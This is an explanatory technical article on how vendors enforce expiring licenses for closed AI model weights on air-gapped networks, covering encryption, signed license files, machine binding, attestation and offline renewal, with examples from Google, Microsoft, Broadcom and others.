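# Time-limited keys and offline license renewal for AI models on disconnected networks

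## Closed models on disconnected networks and why vendors want access to end

A time-limited license lets a customer run an AI model until a set date. Software vendors have sold such licenses for decades. The end date matters more when a vendor wants to keep the model's inner workings secret but the model runs on a customer's computers with no outside connection. The vendor cannot switch the model off remotely, so whatever ends the customer's access must already be on site.

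An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with the unencrypted weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, while developers of closed models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini keep the weights secret and sell only the use of the model, normally over the internet. As a result, companies cannot ordinarily deploy a proprietary model by themselves, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

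Banks, hospitals and law firms often work under rules that bar them from sending certain data to anyone else's servers or out of the country, though their machines may still connect to outside networks. An air gap is stricter. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside world, so data crosses only on carried media or through a one-way link. "On premises" describes only where a machine is, so the vendor may still be able to reach it over a network unless it is also air-gapped. Reports often fail to distinguish the two. When Google made Gemini generally available for air-gapped sites in August 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) named three Singaporean government agencies, the Japanese telecom company KDDI and the firm Liquid C2 as early adopters, but did not specify which of them had an air gap.

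### What the vendor loses

In a cloud service, every request passes through machines that the vendor or its partner controls, which gives the vendor most of its power over the customer. When the model runs behind an air gap, the vendor can no longer revoke access before the agreed end date. It also stops receiving usage reports, so it cannot bill by actual use or notice misuse. And it cannot force an update, so a model with a known flaw may keep running for years.

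Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, documents these losses in the current edition of *Offline Mode*. A server in this mode cannot check a customer's access keys online and does not receive new model versions. Remote management and monitoring still need a connection. If the customer has turned on access checks for stored models, the server will not start offline until someone sets an option that bypasses those checks. Roboflow reserves this option for trusted sites with a single customer.

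A vendor might want to end access because the customer has stopped paying or has broken the rules of use, or it may have no choice. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, lists changed terms of use, the retirement of a model and an export ban as events in which the customer has no say. Cornelißen means this as a warning to buyers, but these events are also reasons for a vendor to want some kind of off switch.

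An expiry date restores part of that switch, because the vendor can end access by withholding the next license, without reaching the machine. The cutoff takes effect only when the current license expires. Suppose each license is valid for a period L and the customer renews just as the old one runs out. A vendor that decides to cut the customer off at a random moment will wait L/2 on average and L at worst. With one-year licenses, that means six months of unwanted access on average. Renewal also gives the vendor a regular occasion to ask for usage figures or deliver a newer model, though nothing forces the customer to report the figures honestly.

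### Encryption, signatures and attestation

Encryption uses a secret number, the key, to turn readable data into data that looks random. The vendor encrypts the weights W with a key K, called the content key, by computing C = E(K, W), where E is the encryption method, and ships C. The customer's machine recovers the weights with the matching decryption method D, so that D(K, C) = W. The content key is typically 32 bytes long, while the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a vendor can deliver the large file once and then control only the short key.

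The content key also needs protection on its way to the customer. The vendor can encrypt it with a wrapping key, which is used only to deliver the content key to one machine. The machine often has a pair of keys for this purpose. The vendor encrypts the content key with the public key, which anyone may know, and the machine decrypts it with the private key, which stays inside the machine.

Decryption doesn't depend on the date, so a key that decrypts the weights today will still decrypt them in ten years. When a license expires, a program compares the end date with a clock and stops using the key, or never requests it. A time-limited key is therefore an ordinary key controlled by a program that checks the time, and most attacks on such keys target the program, the clock or the stored record of earlier dates.

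A digital signature protects the end date. The vendor computes the signature from the contents of the license file using a private key, and the program at the customer's site checks it with the matching public key. The check needs no network, so it works on an air-gapped network. A customer who changes 2027 to 2037 in the signed file invalidates the signature and cannot produce a new one. But a signature does not hide the file's contents or stop anyone from copying it.

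Signatures are easy to confuse with checksums. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how staff download the software on a connected machine, carry it across on a portable drive and verify it with a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file. A checksum reveals damage in transit, but anyone can compute one, so it proves who made the file only if the checksum itself came from a trustworthy source.

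All this protects the weights on disk, but the machine has to decrypt them into memory to run the model, and on an ordinary computer an administrator can read that memory. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator by encrypting their memory and blocking the operating system from reading it. A confidential virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside such an environment. Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so the isolation has to extend to those too. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's platform supports it on both CPUs and graphics processors.

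The vendor still needs to know that the right software is running in there. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware of which code it is running, and a vendor can use it to decide whether to hand over a key:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code in the isolated part.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
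4. If they match, the verifier releases the content key to that code.

A customer who patched the program to ignore the end date would change its fingerprint and get no key. The third step is difficult for an air-gapped site because the verifier is normally a server that the vendor runs, which the site cannot reach. Either a device on the premises has to do the checking or the vendor has to do it before delivery.

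### How long products run without contact

Google sells Gemini for use with or without a connection. The connected product, Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected, runs on a single certified Dell server with eight Nvidia graphics processors, which a Google technician sets up on site. It entered public preview on September 3, 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). The model runs in confidential virtual machines, a design meant to protect both model weights and customers' prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*.

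Google Cloud requires a constant internet connection so that the server can keep proving its state, a process called remote attestation. The server and Google exchange a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If it stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google describes this as a security measure and does not mention billing. It would also work as a way to revoke access, because a customer who disconnected the server could keep using the virtual machines for only about 30 minutes.

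Roboflow chose a much longer interval. An older edition of Roboflow's *Offline Mode*, still online in Hindi in May 2026, describes a server that stores weights for up to 30 days under what the company calls a lease. Each prediction includes the number of days left. Once fewer than seven remain, the server tries to renew the lease every hour until it succeeds, which resets the counter to 30. A machine with a working connection therefore always has between 7 and 30 days left on its lease. Roboflow gave the example of an autonomous vehicle without reliable internet access.

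That arrangement suits a patchy connection better than a true air gap. Renewal goes over the internet or through a license server, a relay that Roboflow's customers can place at the edge of their network, so the lease expires after a month on a machine that can reach neither. It is unclear whether the one-month limit still applies. The current edition describes preparing a server for an air-gapped site and gives no number of days. But in *Issue with running Workflows Offline*, a mid-2026 thread on the company's forum, a reply to a customer says that stored models run offline "until the cached lease expires".

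Some products have no heartbeat at all. Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, the platform on which Gemini became generally available in 2025, does not require any connection to Google Cloud, so a missed signal cannot stop a model there. Microsoft's Azure containers for disconnected use and the Gemini appliance that the cloud company Cirrascale sells also belong in this market. Access to a model on such a site can end at a set time only through a contract, people with access to the machines, or a license that expires.

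### Claude and OpenAI models in customers' data centers

On December 2, 2026, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began offering Claude inside customers' buildings through AWS AI Factories. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) says this is the first time Claude models have been available on premises, and that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements. AWS offers OpenAI models in the same way. The customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and runs the chips, storage and networking. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) reports that customers can choose Claude Opus, Sonnet or Haiku, and that Claude Fable is available in a limited number of regions.

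The offer is very new. Amazon names the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal-software company Forlex and the oil company Petrobras as organizations looking to bring Claude on premises, while Wheatley describes Akbank as already using it. Amazon's wording is more likely to be accurate, because AWS estimates that installation takes three to six months even once the building is ready.

There is no published basis for thinking that such a site can run disconnected. An AI Factory connects to a parent Region, one of AWS's ordinary groups of cloud data centers, and customers reach it through that Region's console and programming interfaces, according to AWS's FAQ. Only AWS staff may operate the infrastructure. The FAQ predates the Claude launch, but Business Quarter confirmed the day after the launch that the management link to the parent Region remains. Prompts and answers stay in the building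 unless the customer chooses otherwise, but this doesn't show whether the machines could work without a connection. Cornelißen looked for a description of operation without any network and found none from either AWS or Anthropic.

AWS does not say how long an AI Factory would keep working if its connection failed. It does say that Outposts, an older line of AWS equipment for customers' premises, depends on its Region and is not suited to disconnected operation. Outposts is a separate product, so this is only a hint about how AI Factories behave. As of December 2026, AI Factories are best understood as on-premises but connected. AWS and Anthropic do not obviously need an expiring license there, since AWS runs the machines and the two companies decide which models are available. The expiring license is meant for air-gapped customers who run the machines without the vendor.

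### Three people whom expiry might stop

Whether an expiry date works depends on who is trying to run the model after it.

The easiest case is a customer who lets the license lapse without intending to cheat, for example because the person in charge of the contract has left or the purchasing department is late. A few lines of ordinary code that read the clock and stop the model are enough here. But a late renewal may then shut down a system that a hospital or a military unit depends on.

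A customer who knowingly keeps using a model after its license expires is much harder to stop. The customer may do this because the new price is too high or because the vendor has refused to renew. This customer owns the machine, has administrator rights and already holds a license that used to work. Keeping an existing installation running does not require extracting the weights or understanding the encryption. Setting back the clock or restoring last year's copy of the disk might be enough. Customers such as banks and ministries are partly restrained by the risk of a lawsuit and damage to their reputation. But the air gap prevents the vendor from detecting the continued use as well as from switching the model off, so the vendor has to rely more on technical barriers than it would on a connected network.

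A thief with a copy of the model might be a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service, and has no contract to break. How much the license's end date matters depends on what the thief has taken. If the thief has only the encrypted weights, encryption makes them unusable whether or not the license has an end date. A complete stolen machine with a valid license can run the model only until that date, unless the thief succeeds at what an overstaying customer would try. A thief who has the content key or the unencrypted weights can run the model in a different program, which never reads the license.

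## What a license file contains and how it unlocks the weights

A license file is usually a page of text or less. It sets out who may run which model, on which machine and until when, and it carries the vendor's signature. Some license files also contain the content key in wrapped (encrypted) form. Including the key lets the license protect the weights themselves, which may otherwise be readable to anyone who has the disk.

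### The fields

Offline licenses tend to hold more than online ones. Replicated, a company that helps software vendors ship products to customers' own servers, lists the contents of both kinds on its community forum. Every Replicated license holds an identifier and a token for downloading the software. The air-gap version adds a limit on the number of machines, start and expiration dates, and a signature. Presumably the file has to include these terms because a disconnected program can't fetch them from a server.

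Speechmatics' *Licensing* includes a sample license for speech-recognition software. The file lists the customer, the contract and the permitted features, such as live transcription. The license starts on October 24, 2022 and ends on October 16, 2024. The file also contains a signed token, a block of encoded text that the software can verify. No visible field identifies a machine. According to an older Speechmatics guide, customers can supply the token alone, so the readable fields seem to be mostly for people, and editing the end date there would probably have no effect.

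The end date needs a definition. In the older guide, a license runs until 00:00 UTC on its expiry date, so a license marked "notValidAfter" January 1 stops working when December 31 ends in UTC, which is 8 a.m. on January 1 in Singapore.

A license can also limit the number of times the software is used. The security company Thales says its customer Eyedea, an AI firm, issues trial licenses that expire after either three months or a set number of executions.

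Here is an invented license that contains everything a vendor might want for a large model:

```json
{
  "license_id": "L-20418",
  "customer": "Example Bank",
  "model": "example-model",
  "model_version": "4.1",
  "machine_key_fingerprint": "51be...90d3",
  "valid_from": "2027-01-01T00:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2028-01-01T00:00:00Z",
  "limits": { "max_graphics_processors": 8 },
  "wrapped_content_key": "mYx3...Qg==",
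  "signing_key_id": 3,
  "signature": "kT8v...7w=="
}
```

The machine key fingerprint is a short code computed from the public key of the one machine that may use the license. The signing key number identifies which of the vendor's public keys the program should use to check the signature, so the vendor can introduce a new signing key without invalidating old licenses.

### From signature to running model

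Before sending the file, the vendor takes all the fields except the signature as one string of bytes, m, and computes s = Sign(a, m), where a is the vendor's private signing key. The matching public key, A, ships inside the software. When someone starts the model, a program on the customer's machine works through the following steps:

1. It computes Verify(A, m, s), which is true only if the holder of a signed exactly these bytes.
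2. It compares the model version and the machine key fingerprint with what it finds on the site.
3. It reads the clock and checks that the time falls between the start and end dates.
4. It unwraps the content key with the machine's private key b, computing K = Unwrap(b, K′), where K′ is the wrapped key from the file.
5. It decrypts the weights, W = D(K, C), and loads them into the memory of the graphics processors.

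The signature has to cover all the fields together. Suppose a vendor signed the terms but not the wrapped key. A customer with a ten-year license for a cheap model and a one-month trial of an expensive one could then paste the expensive model's wrapped key into the ten-year file. The program might accept the altered file, depending on how carefully it checked the model version.

Engineers call steps 4 and 5 envelope encryption. If the weights fill 500 gigabytes and a vendor has 100 customers, encrypting the weights separately for each customer produces 50 terabytes of files. With envelope encryption, the vendor makes one encrypted copy for everybody and wraps the content key 100 times. Each wrapped key takes 384 bytes if the vendor uses a 3,072-bit key for RSA, a common public-key method. But every customer then depends on the same content key, so a single leak lets anyone who has the shared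 file open it. A cautious vendor may accept the extra copying and use a different content key for each customer.

The program needs to repeat the check in step 3 while the model runs, and clear the weights from memory if the check fails. If it reads the date only at startup, a loaded model will keep running after the license ends, perhaps for months, until someone restarts the machine.

### Date-check licenses and key-carrying licenses

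A vendor can leave out steps 4 and 5 and store the weights unencrypted, so that the program uses the license only to check whether it may run. We can call this a date-check license. With a key-carrying license, like the sample above, the weights stay encrypted on the disk and the license file supplies the content key.

An administrator can defeat a date-check license in several ways. The signature prevents the administrator from changing the end date in the file, but the program that checks the signature is on the same disk. Changing a few bytes of that program can make it skip the date check. The administrator can also replace the vendor's public key with a homemade one and sign a new license with any end date. The simplest way is to copy the weights and load them into another program. This requires knowing the model's architecture, meaning how the numbers fit together, but free software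 already runs many common architectures.

When a license carries the content key, someone who has the model files but has never had a license can't decrypt the weights. Changing the program doesn't help, because the key isn't on the disk. They have to get it from a licensed machine, the vendor, or another customer who shares it.

The encryption protects the weights well against outsiders, but much less against a customer whose license has expired. This customer still has the old license file, the wrapped key in it and the machine that can unwrap that key. If the machine's private key is an ordinary file, a short program can perform steps 4 and 5 and skip step 3. The vendor therefore still depends mostly on the date check to stop a former customer from using the weights.

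| Who wants to run the model | What it takes with a date-check license | What it takes with a key-carrying license |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with the model files and no license | Load the weights in another program | Obtain the content key |
| A customer whose license has expired | Load the weights in another program, remove the date check or replace the public key | Unwrap the old license's content key without the date check |
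| A customer who wants to use a second machine | Copy the files and remove any machine check | Copy the first machine's private key or the unwrapped content key |

Date-check licenses are still useful because they are easy to implement, work with unmodified model files and stop customers from accidentally using a model after their license expires. They may be enough for a vendor that sells support or convenient software for a model whose weights are already public. They do not protect closed weights, because the customer receives the weights in a usable form.

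### Why a key never stops working

As the first section explained, the only inputs to decryption are the key K and the encrypted weights C. The date is not an input, so an "expired" key still works, but some program is written not to use it.

A vendor can't enforce an expiry date just by mixing today's date into the calculation that produces K, because whoever runs the calculation can enter an earlier date. The date helps only if it comes from a source that the operator can't imitate or reset, and if the operator can't save K. Both conditions depend on the machine that handles the key.

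PKCS #11, a standard published by OASIS, defines how programs communicate with smart cards and hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and use them on a program's behalf. A key under this standard can have a start date and an end date, but OASIS says these are "for reference only" and that any restriction based on them "is up to the application". The device may therefore not enforce an end date that a developer sets on a content key.

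Thales' *Additional Attribute Types* documents hardware security modules that go beyond the standard by using the same two dates to control when a key can be used. An administrator can also set a maximum number of uses, which the ordinary command for changing settings cannot raise afterward. This is an improvement over a check in a program on the customer's disk, because the code that enforces the date runs inside a device that is hard to open or modify. But if the module unwraps the content key and sends it to the host computer in January, anyone who kept a copy can still use it after the module stops unwrapping the key in December.

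Cryptography can end access for good if every copy of the key is destroyed. *File System Design with Assured Delete* describes a file system that works this way. Perlman explains that the main difficulty is that people store copies of a key in several places to avoid losing it too early, which makes it hard to be sure later that all the copies are gone. Perlman proposes handing the short-lived keys to an outside service that reliably deletes them, but an air-gapped site can't reach such a service. The customer holds the copies and has good reason to keep one if they want to go on using the model.

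### Time-lock puzzles and timed-release encryption

Since the 1990s, cryptographers have worked on encryption that keeps a message locked until a set date. The names of these methods make them look suitable for licenses, but a license has to lock the weights after a set date.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, proposed hiding a key behind a calculation that takes a predictable time. The sender picks two large secret prime numbers p and q, multiplies them to get n, and chooses a number a. If the solver's computer can perform S squarings per second and the delay should be T seconds, the sender sets t = T × S and publishes

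K + a^(2^t) mod n

along with n, a and t. To recover K, the solver has to start with a and square it t times, taking the remainder after division by n each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are barely faster than one. At a million squarings per second, a delay of one year needs about 31.5 trillion of them. The sender can take a shortcut. Knowing p and q, the sender first computes e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then a^e mod n, which gives the same result almost at once.

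A time-lock puzzle fixes the number of steps needed to solve it, but the time per step depends on the hardware. Rivest published a puzzle in 1999 that was supposed to last 35 years. Sayadi, Jin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* that it was solved in 2019, 15 years early. One solver took three years and three months on an ordinary desktop processor, and a separate group took two months on custom hardware. Sayadi and colleagues' own version ties the puzzle to a particular chip whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing differences. A solver has to query that chip repeatedly and can't substitute a faster computer, which makes the delay more predictable, provided that nobody can clone the chip or predict its responses in software.

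A puzzle doesn't help to end a license, because it only sets the earliest time at which someone can learn K. K is a 32-byte number, so whoever solves the puzzle can write it down and use it forever. At best, a vendor could use a puzzle to enforce a license's start date, and even then the customer would have to keep a computer squaring numbers for the whole delay.

Rivest and his coauthors also described trusted agents who publish a secret at regular intervals. The sender encrypts a message so that it opens with the secret for a chosen date. The agents compute each secret from the one that follows it, s(t − 1) = f(s(t)), where f is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Anyone with today's secret can therefore calculate all the earlier ones but none of the later ones. Rivest and his coauthors intended old messages to stay readable, and write that the message can be recovered at time t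 "and at any later time".

*Time-Specific Encryption* (Paterson and Quaglia, 2010) introduced a scheme that appears to set an end date for decryption as well as a start date. A server broadcasts a new key at the start of each time unit. The sender chooses an interval, and the receiver can decrypt only with a key broadcast during that interval. If a vendor encrypted the content key for January to December 2027, a key broadcast in 2028 would not open it.

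This kind of encryption doesn't stop a customer from using a saved key after the interval ends. *Epass* (2025), a paper on blockchain payments that uses it, defines decryption as a function of a public key, the ciphertext and a time key. The current time is not an input, so a customer who saved the key broadcast in June 2027 can still use it in 2035. The interval only limits which time keys work. A customer who received no broadcast during the interval stays locked out, but a vendor can achieve the same result by not sending a license. An air-gapped site would also need someone to carry the broadcasts in.

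### Microsoft's disconnected containers

For years, Microsoft has sold AI models with licenses that carry decryption keys. Its disconnected containers are software packages that run without an internet connection and handle speech recognition, speech synthesis, translation, text analysis and the reading of documents such as invoices. The customer downloads each package as a container image, and Microsoft says the license files are "used as keys to decrypt certain files within each container image".

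To get a license, a customer must apply with a business reason for running offline, and Microsoft approves or rejects the application within 10 business days. According to Microsoft's FAQ, the applicant needs an enterprise agreement or something equivalent, and should be a strategic customer or partner. The images are on Microsoft's public registry, but a customer without approval can't run them.

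Microsoft's *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments* describes the setup for the document models. The customer buys a plan, downloads the image and starts it once on a connected machine with a setting that fetches the license file, which has an expiration date. The container then runs offline, as long as the customer attaches the folder with the license and another folder for usage records. Connected customers use the same image, so the license file makes offline use possible.

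When Microsoft changes the encrypted files in a new image, a license that works with the old image may fail to start the new one. Microsoft therefore recommends downloading a new license whenever there is a new image. These failures suggest that the license is tied to the encrypted files and does more than carry a date.

The documentation doesn't name the encrypted files or confirm that they include the models' weights. It also doesn't explain how the container enforces the expiration date. But some code must compare that date with a clock, because the key in an expired license can still decrypt the files in the image it came with.

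Customers pay for each year in full and in advance. They have until midnight UTC on the last day to decline another year. Under Microsoft's product terms, a trial lasts one month and can be renewed up to twice, for a maximum of three months. Ghosh (2024), in *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, asked on Microsoft's support forum about a customer testing Chinese speech recognition on an air-gapped network. The container had displayed a warning that its license would expire in three days. A Microsoft employee replied that trials last three months, and that the customer could then buy an annual license or move to a connected version.

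None of these containers holds a frontier language model, and no GPT model is on the list. All of them run on ordinary CPUs, and Microsoft recommends 24 gigabytes of memory for each of the document models, while the weights of a large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. The containers show that a large company can routinely sell AI software under licenses that expire and carry keys. But the models they protect are far less valuable than a frontier model. A customer who broke the date check would gain an old translation or speech model that has good free substitutes. A thief, or a customer trying to keep using a model after its license expired, would put much more effort into a frontier model.

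Microsoft ties each license to its approved container and doesn't mention tying it to a machine. Another version of Microsoft's FAQ says customers can buy containers in the public cloud and transfer them, along with their dependencies, to sovereign clouds (separate clouds for particular governments or countries). That would be difficult if the license worked only on the computer that downloaded it.

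### Tying a license to one machine

If a license isn't tied to a machine, a customer who pays for one server can copy the license to ten, or pass it to another organization along with the model. Some methods for preventing this are much stronger than others.

The cheapest way to tie a license to one machine is a hardware fingerprint, a code computed from details such as the serial numbers of the processor, disk and network card. The customer sends the fingerprint to the vendor, the vendor puts it in the license, and the program checks it against the machine at startup. Phonexia's *Licensing (technical details)* describes this option for speech software, along with a USB key that the company supplies for offline use. Customers can move the key to a replacement server if the old one breaks. In Fortinet's *Applying the license in an offline or air-gapped network*, which covers a security product,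 the device reads the serial number and expiry date from the uploaded file and verifies the date.

Serial numbers aren't secret, so a customer can set up a virtual machine that reports the ones the license requires. The customer can also change the program to skip the comparison. Deriving the wrapping key from the fingerprint adds little protection, because anyone who can read the serial numbers can derive the same key. Fingerprints also cause trouble for honest customers, because replacing a failed disk may invalidate the license on a network where getting a new license takes days.

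A security chip gives the machine an identity that software can't copy. The usual kind is a trusted platform module, or TPM, which most business computers already contain. LicenseSpring's *TPM Licensing* describes a product that generates a pair of keys inside the chip. The private key never leaves the chip, and the licensing company receives only the public key. The machine must sign each later request with the private key. Irdeto, which sells protection for AI models, advertises time-based licenses combined with binding to processor identifiers or secure chips.

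How well the chip protects the weights depends on what its key is used for. LicenseSpring uses a signing key, which lets a remote server recognize the machine. An offline program could use such a key in the same way, by sending the chip a random number and checking the signature it returns. But this check only passes or fails, and an administrator can modify the program to treat every result as a pass. If the chip instead holds the private key that unwraps the content key, even a modified program needs the chip to decrypt the weights. In that case, copying the disk and license to a second machine doesn't unlock the weights, because that machine's chip holds a different key.

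The customer could still get around the expiry date on the original machine, because a chip that unwraps the content key for any program will also unwrap it for a modified one after the license expires. The vendor therefore needs the chip to release the key only to approved software. A TPM can do this by itself, through a feature called sealing. As the computer starts, each stage records a fingerprint of the next stage in the chip, and the chip releases a sealed key only if the recorded fingerprints match the approved ones. If the customer removes the date check from a program that is part of this chain, the fingerprint changes and the key stays locked. A routine operating system update also changes the fingerprint, so the vendor has to approve every update and seal the key again.

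Attestation can do the same for code inside a trusted execution environment, and there is less to approve because only the isolated code is checked. But the verifier is normally a server on the internet, which an air-gapped site can't reach. Intel's OpenVINO Security Add-on, for example, lets a developer issue licenses for AI models with a time limit or a maximum number of runs, and Intel describes a version in which the keys are available only inside a trusted execution environment. However, according to the OpenVINO guide, the customer's machine must reach the vendor's license service over the internet when it loads a model, so the add-on can't be used on an air-gapped network.

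A vendor could put the verifier on the premises instead, for example in a sealed device that holds the content key. The device sends the processor a random number. The isolated code creates a new pair of keys, and the processor signs a statement containing the random number, the new public key and the fingerprint of the code. The device checks the signature and the fingerprint, then encrypts the content key with the new public key, so that only the isolated code can read it. The random number prevents the customer from replaying an old statement. The device also needs the chip manufacturer's certificates and lists of chips with known flaws, and on an air-gapped site someone has to carry in updates to those lists on physical media. None of the AI products described above has a documented local check of this kind.

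If this check works, the customer can no longer get the content key by editing the program. They would have to try something harder, such as giving the approved program a false date or breaking the isolation that protects its memory.

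## Renewing and re-keying without a network link

To keep using a model, a customer has to replace the license before it expires. On an air-gapped network, a person has to carry the new license file in, usually after someone has carried a request file out. Anyone who handles these files could copy, alter or reuse them, so the machine and the vendor each need a way to check what they receive.

### A renewal step by step

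Suppose the bank in the sample license above wants another year. The exchange could go like this:

1. The machine generates a large random number and stores it. It writes a request file containing that number, its key fingerprint, its current license number and its usage since the last renewal, and signs the file with a private key.
2. An employee copies the request to a portable drive. After security staff have checked that nothing confidential is on it, the employee uploads the file from a connected computer.
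3. The vendor verifies the signature with the public key it recorded when the bank registered the machine. It also checks that the bank has paid and that nobody has submitted this random number before.
4. The vendor writes a new license with a later end date, copies the random number into it, wraps the content key for that machine and signs the file.
5. Security staff scan the reply for malicious software, and the employee carries it in.
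6. The machine verifies the vendor's signature and compares the fingerprint and the random number with its own. If everything matches, it installs the license and deletes the stored number, so the same reply won't work twice.

| Part of the exchange | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| Machine key fingerprint in the reply | Using the license on another machine |
| Random number in the reply | Replay, meaning that someone installs an old but genuine reply again |
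| Vendor's signature on the reply | Forging a license or changing its terms |
| Machine's signature on the request | Requesting a license in another machine's name, or changing the usage figures on the way |

Replay matters even before an old license expires, because the customer may have since agreed to narrower terms. Suppose the bank's January license covers 16 graphics processors until December, and in June the bank agrees to cut down to 8 for a lower price. The January file is still genuine and unexpired, and it names the right machine, so a program that checked only those things would let the bank reinstall it. With the random number, the machine rejects the January file because the number in it no longer matches the one the machine has stored. This works only as long as the machine's stored data is intact, since restoring an old copy of the disk can bring the old number back.

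The usage figures are the weakest part of the request. The signature proves which machine sent them, but an administrator who controls the reporting program can have it sign a false total. The vendor can look for implausible figures, such as a running total that has gone down. Customers also worry that usage figures could expose sensitive activity, since a sudden rise in a defense ministry's use of a model might reveal to outsiders that an operation is under way. Some will agree only to rough totals.

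### VMware's request and response files

VMware Cloud Foundation is Broadcom's software for running a private cloud on a customer's own servers. Broadcom documents the software's offline license renewals in detail. Although the software is not an AI model, the same licensing system covers an AI add-on that Broadcom sells with Nvidia.

In version 9.0, a management program called VCF Operations handles the licenses on the customer's side. Broadcom's *Procedure for Replacing VCF Operations 9.0.x and Licenses in Disconnected Environments* describes how to register the program at a site without internet access. An administrator downloads a .data request file, carries it to a connected workstation and uploads it to Broadcom's customer portal. The portal provides a .json response file, which the administrator carries back and uploads to VCF Operations.

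After that, the customer has to report usage at least every 180 days. According to Broadcom's *Licensing for VMware Cloud Foundation 9.0* (2025), the customer does this by uploading a usage file to the portal and bringing back an updated license file. Broadcom says the usage file contains no personal or customer data. The portal also checks where the file comes from. Broadcom's *VCF Operations 9.0 registration fails* lists an error message for a usage file that is invalid because the installation isn't registered to that account.

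Each renewal keeps the license valid for another 180 days, but never past the end of the contract, according to Broadcom's *License Expiry Date Discrepancy in VCF 9.0.x after License addition*. The new end date is therefore

end date = min(renewal date + 180 days, end of contract).

Two 180-day periods cover only 360 days, so a customer with a one-year contract needs two renewals after the initial license, the second for the last five days. A three-year contract needs at least six renewals.

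If the customer misses a report, workloads (the programs and virtual machines on the servers) keep running, but the customer can no longer manage them or create new ones. Broadcom's *License within VVF or VCF environment show as expiring earlier than expected* adds that the product treats the licenses as expired and disconnects the servers from vCenter, the software that controls them. The customer then can't start any workload operations, which presumably includes restarting a stopped virtual machine. The 180-day limit also applies to connected customers, but they can renew by clicking a button.

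Version 9.1, released in May 2026, made registration longer. It uses a separate license server on the customer's premises, and four files now cross the gap instead of two. Lam (2026), in *VCF 9.1*, describes the order:

1. The customer carries out a registration file.
2. The customer carries in a verification file from the portal and gets a confirmation file in return.
3. The customer carries out the confirmation file.
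4. The customer carries in the license.

Lam, an engineer at Broadcom, calls this a challenge and response. In such a scheme, the vendor sends a value that only the holder of a particular secret key can answer correctly. A correct answer would show Broadcom that it is dealing with a working license server, which a copied registration file could not do. Later renewals still take one file in each direction.

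Even the two-file renewal is tedious for an organization with many installations. Lam (2025), *Automating VCF 9.0 Operations License Registration & Import for Air-Gapped Environments*, provides scripts that export and import the files. The 2026 version automates the whole process, but its script logs in to both VCF Operations and Broadcom's portal, so it can run from start to finish only on a computer that reaches both. If there is a real air gap, someone has to split the script in two and carry the files across the gap.

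### Sites where data may enter but never leave

The owners of some even stricter networks let data in, often through a one-way link, but let nothing out. A one-way link, or data diode, can be an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so there is no physical path for a reply. The vendor gets no requests, random numbers or usage reports from such a site, and can't find out whether the last license arrived.

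It makes more sense for a vendor to send one monthly license at a time, without waiting for a request, than to hand over twelve when it installs the model. The vendor can then end access by not sending the next license. A customer who already holds all twelve effectively has a one-year license.

These blind licenses need a substitute for each thing the request used to provide. The vendor can record the machine's public key before the machine goes behind the one-way link. Each license can carry a serial number instead of a random number, and the machine accepts only a number higher than the last one it installed. The customer then can't go back to license 6 after installing license 7, but they can still avoid worse terms in license 8 by not installing it and running on license 7 until it expires. A fixed fee is the obvious choice for billing.

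A hardware failure is harder to deal with. The replacement machine has a new key pair, and its public key, though only a few hundred bytes long, may not leave the site. Broadcom's *VCF 9.0 Licensing* describes "private license files" for approved VMware customers who are not allowed to send out any data. The customer can generate a key pair outside the protected network and paste the public key into Broadcom's portal. Broadcom issues a license for that key, and the customer carries the license and the keys into the site, so no data has to leave it.

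This convenience makes the license easier to copy. The customer creates the private key as an ordinary file with free software, and could import it into a second installation together with the license. For standalone servers in version 9.1, Broadcom's *VCF 9.1 Licensing* describes a license server inside the protected network that limits copying by issuing each server a license that works only on that server. However, the customer also runs the license server, which receives its own key in the same way.

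Broadcom has also given up on enforcing the end date for these customers. When the subscription ends, they "must stop using the product", but the software keeps working. Broadcom doesn't give a reason, but its script for importing the keys has "critical_infra" in its name, so the company probably has power grids and similar systems in mind, where a lost delivery could do far more damage than an unpaid license.

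Broadcom does control upgrades. Each private license specifies a maximum software version, and the customer needs a new license to go beyond it. An AI vendor could similarly let a one-way site run version 4.1 of a model forever but require a new license for version 5. Broadcom enforces the limit with a version check, but an AI vendor could back it up by encrypting each version with a different content key.

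### Wrapping the key again or encrypting the weights again

Re-keying means replacing a key with a new one. A vendor can re-key either the wrapping or the weights themselves, and the two take vastly different amounts of work.

Wrapping the same content key K again is useful for moving a license to a new machine. It adds only 384 bytes to the new license, and the encrypted weights C stay where they are. But K hasn't changed, so anyone who stole it earlier can still open C.

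To encrypt the weights again, the vendor picks a new content key K₂, computes C₂ = E(K₂, W) and delivers the whole file. For a one-terabyte model, the file is about 2.6 billion times the size of the wrapped key. Sending it over a one-way link takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, and most of a day at a tenth of that speed. Staff may then have to scan all of it. Azure Local, Microsoft's product for running parts of its cloud on site, has a similarly large size difference. *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* lists the file with the licensing information at under 1 kilobyte and the software it activates at over 250 gigabytes.

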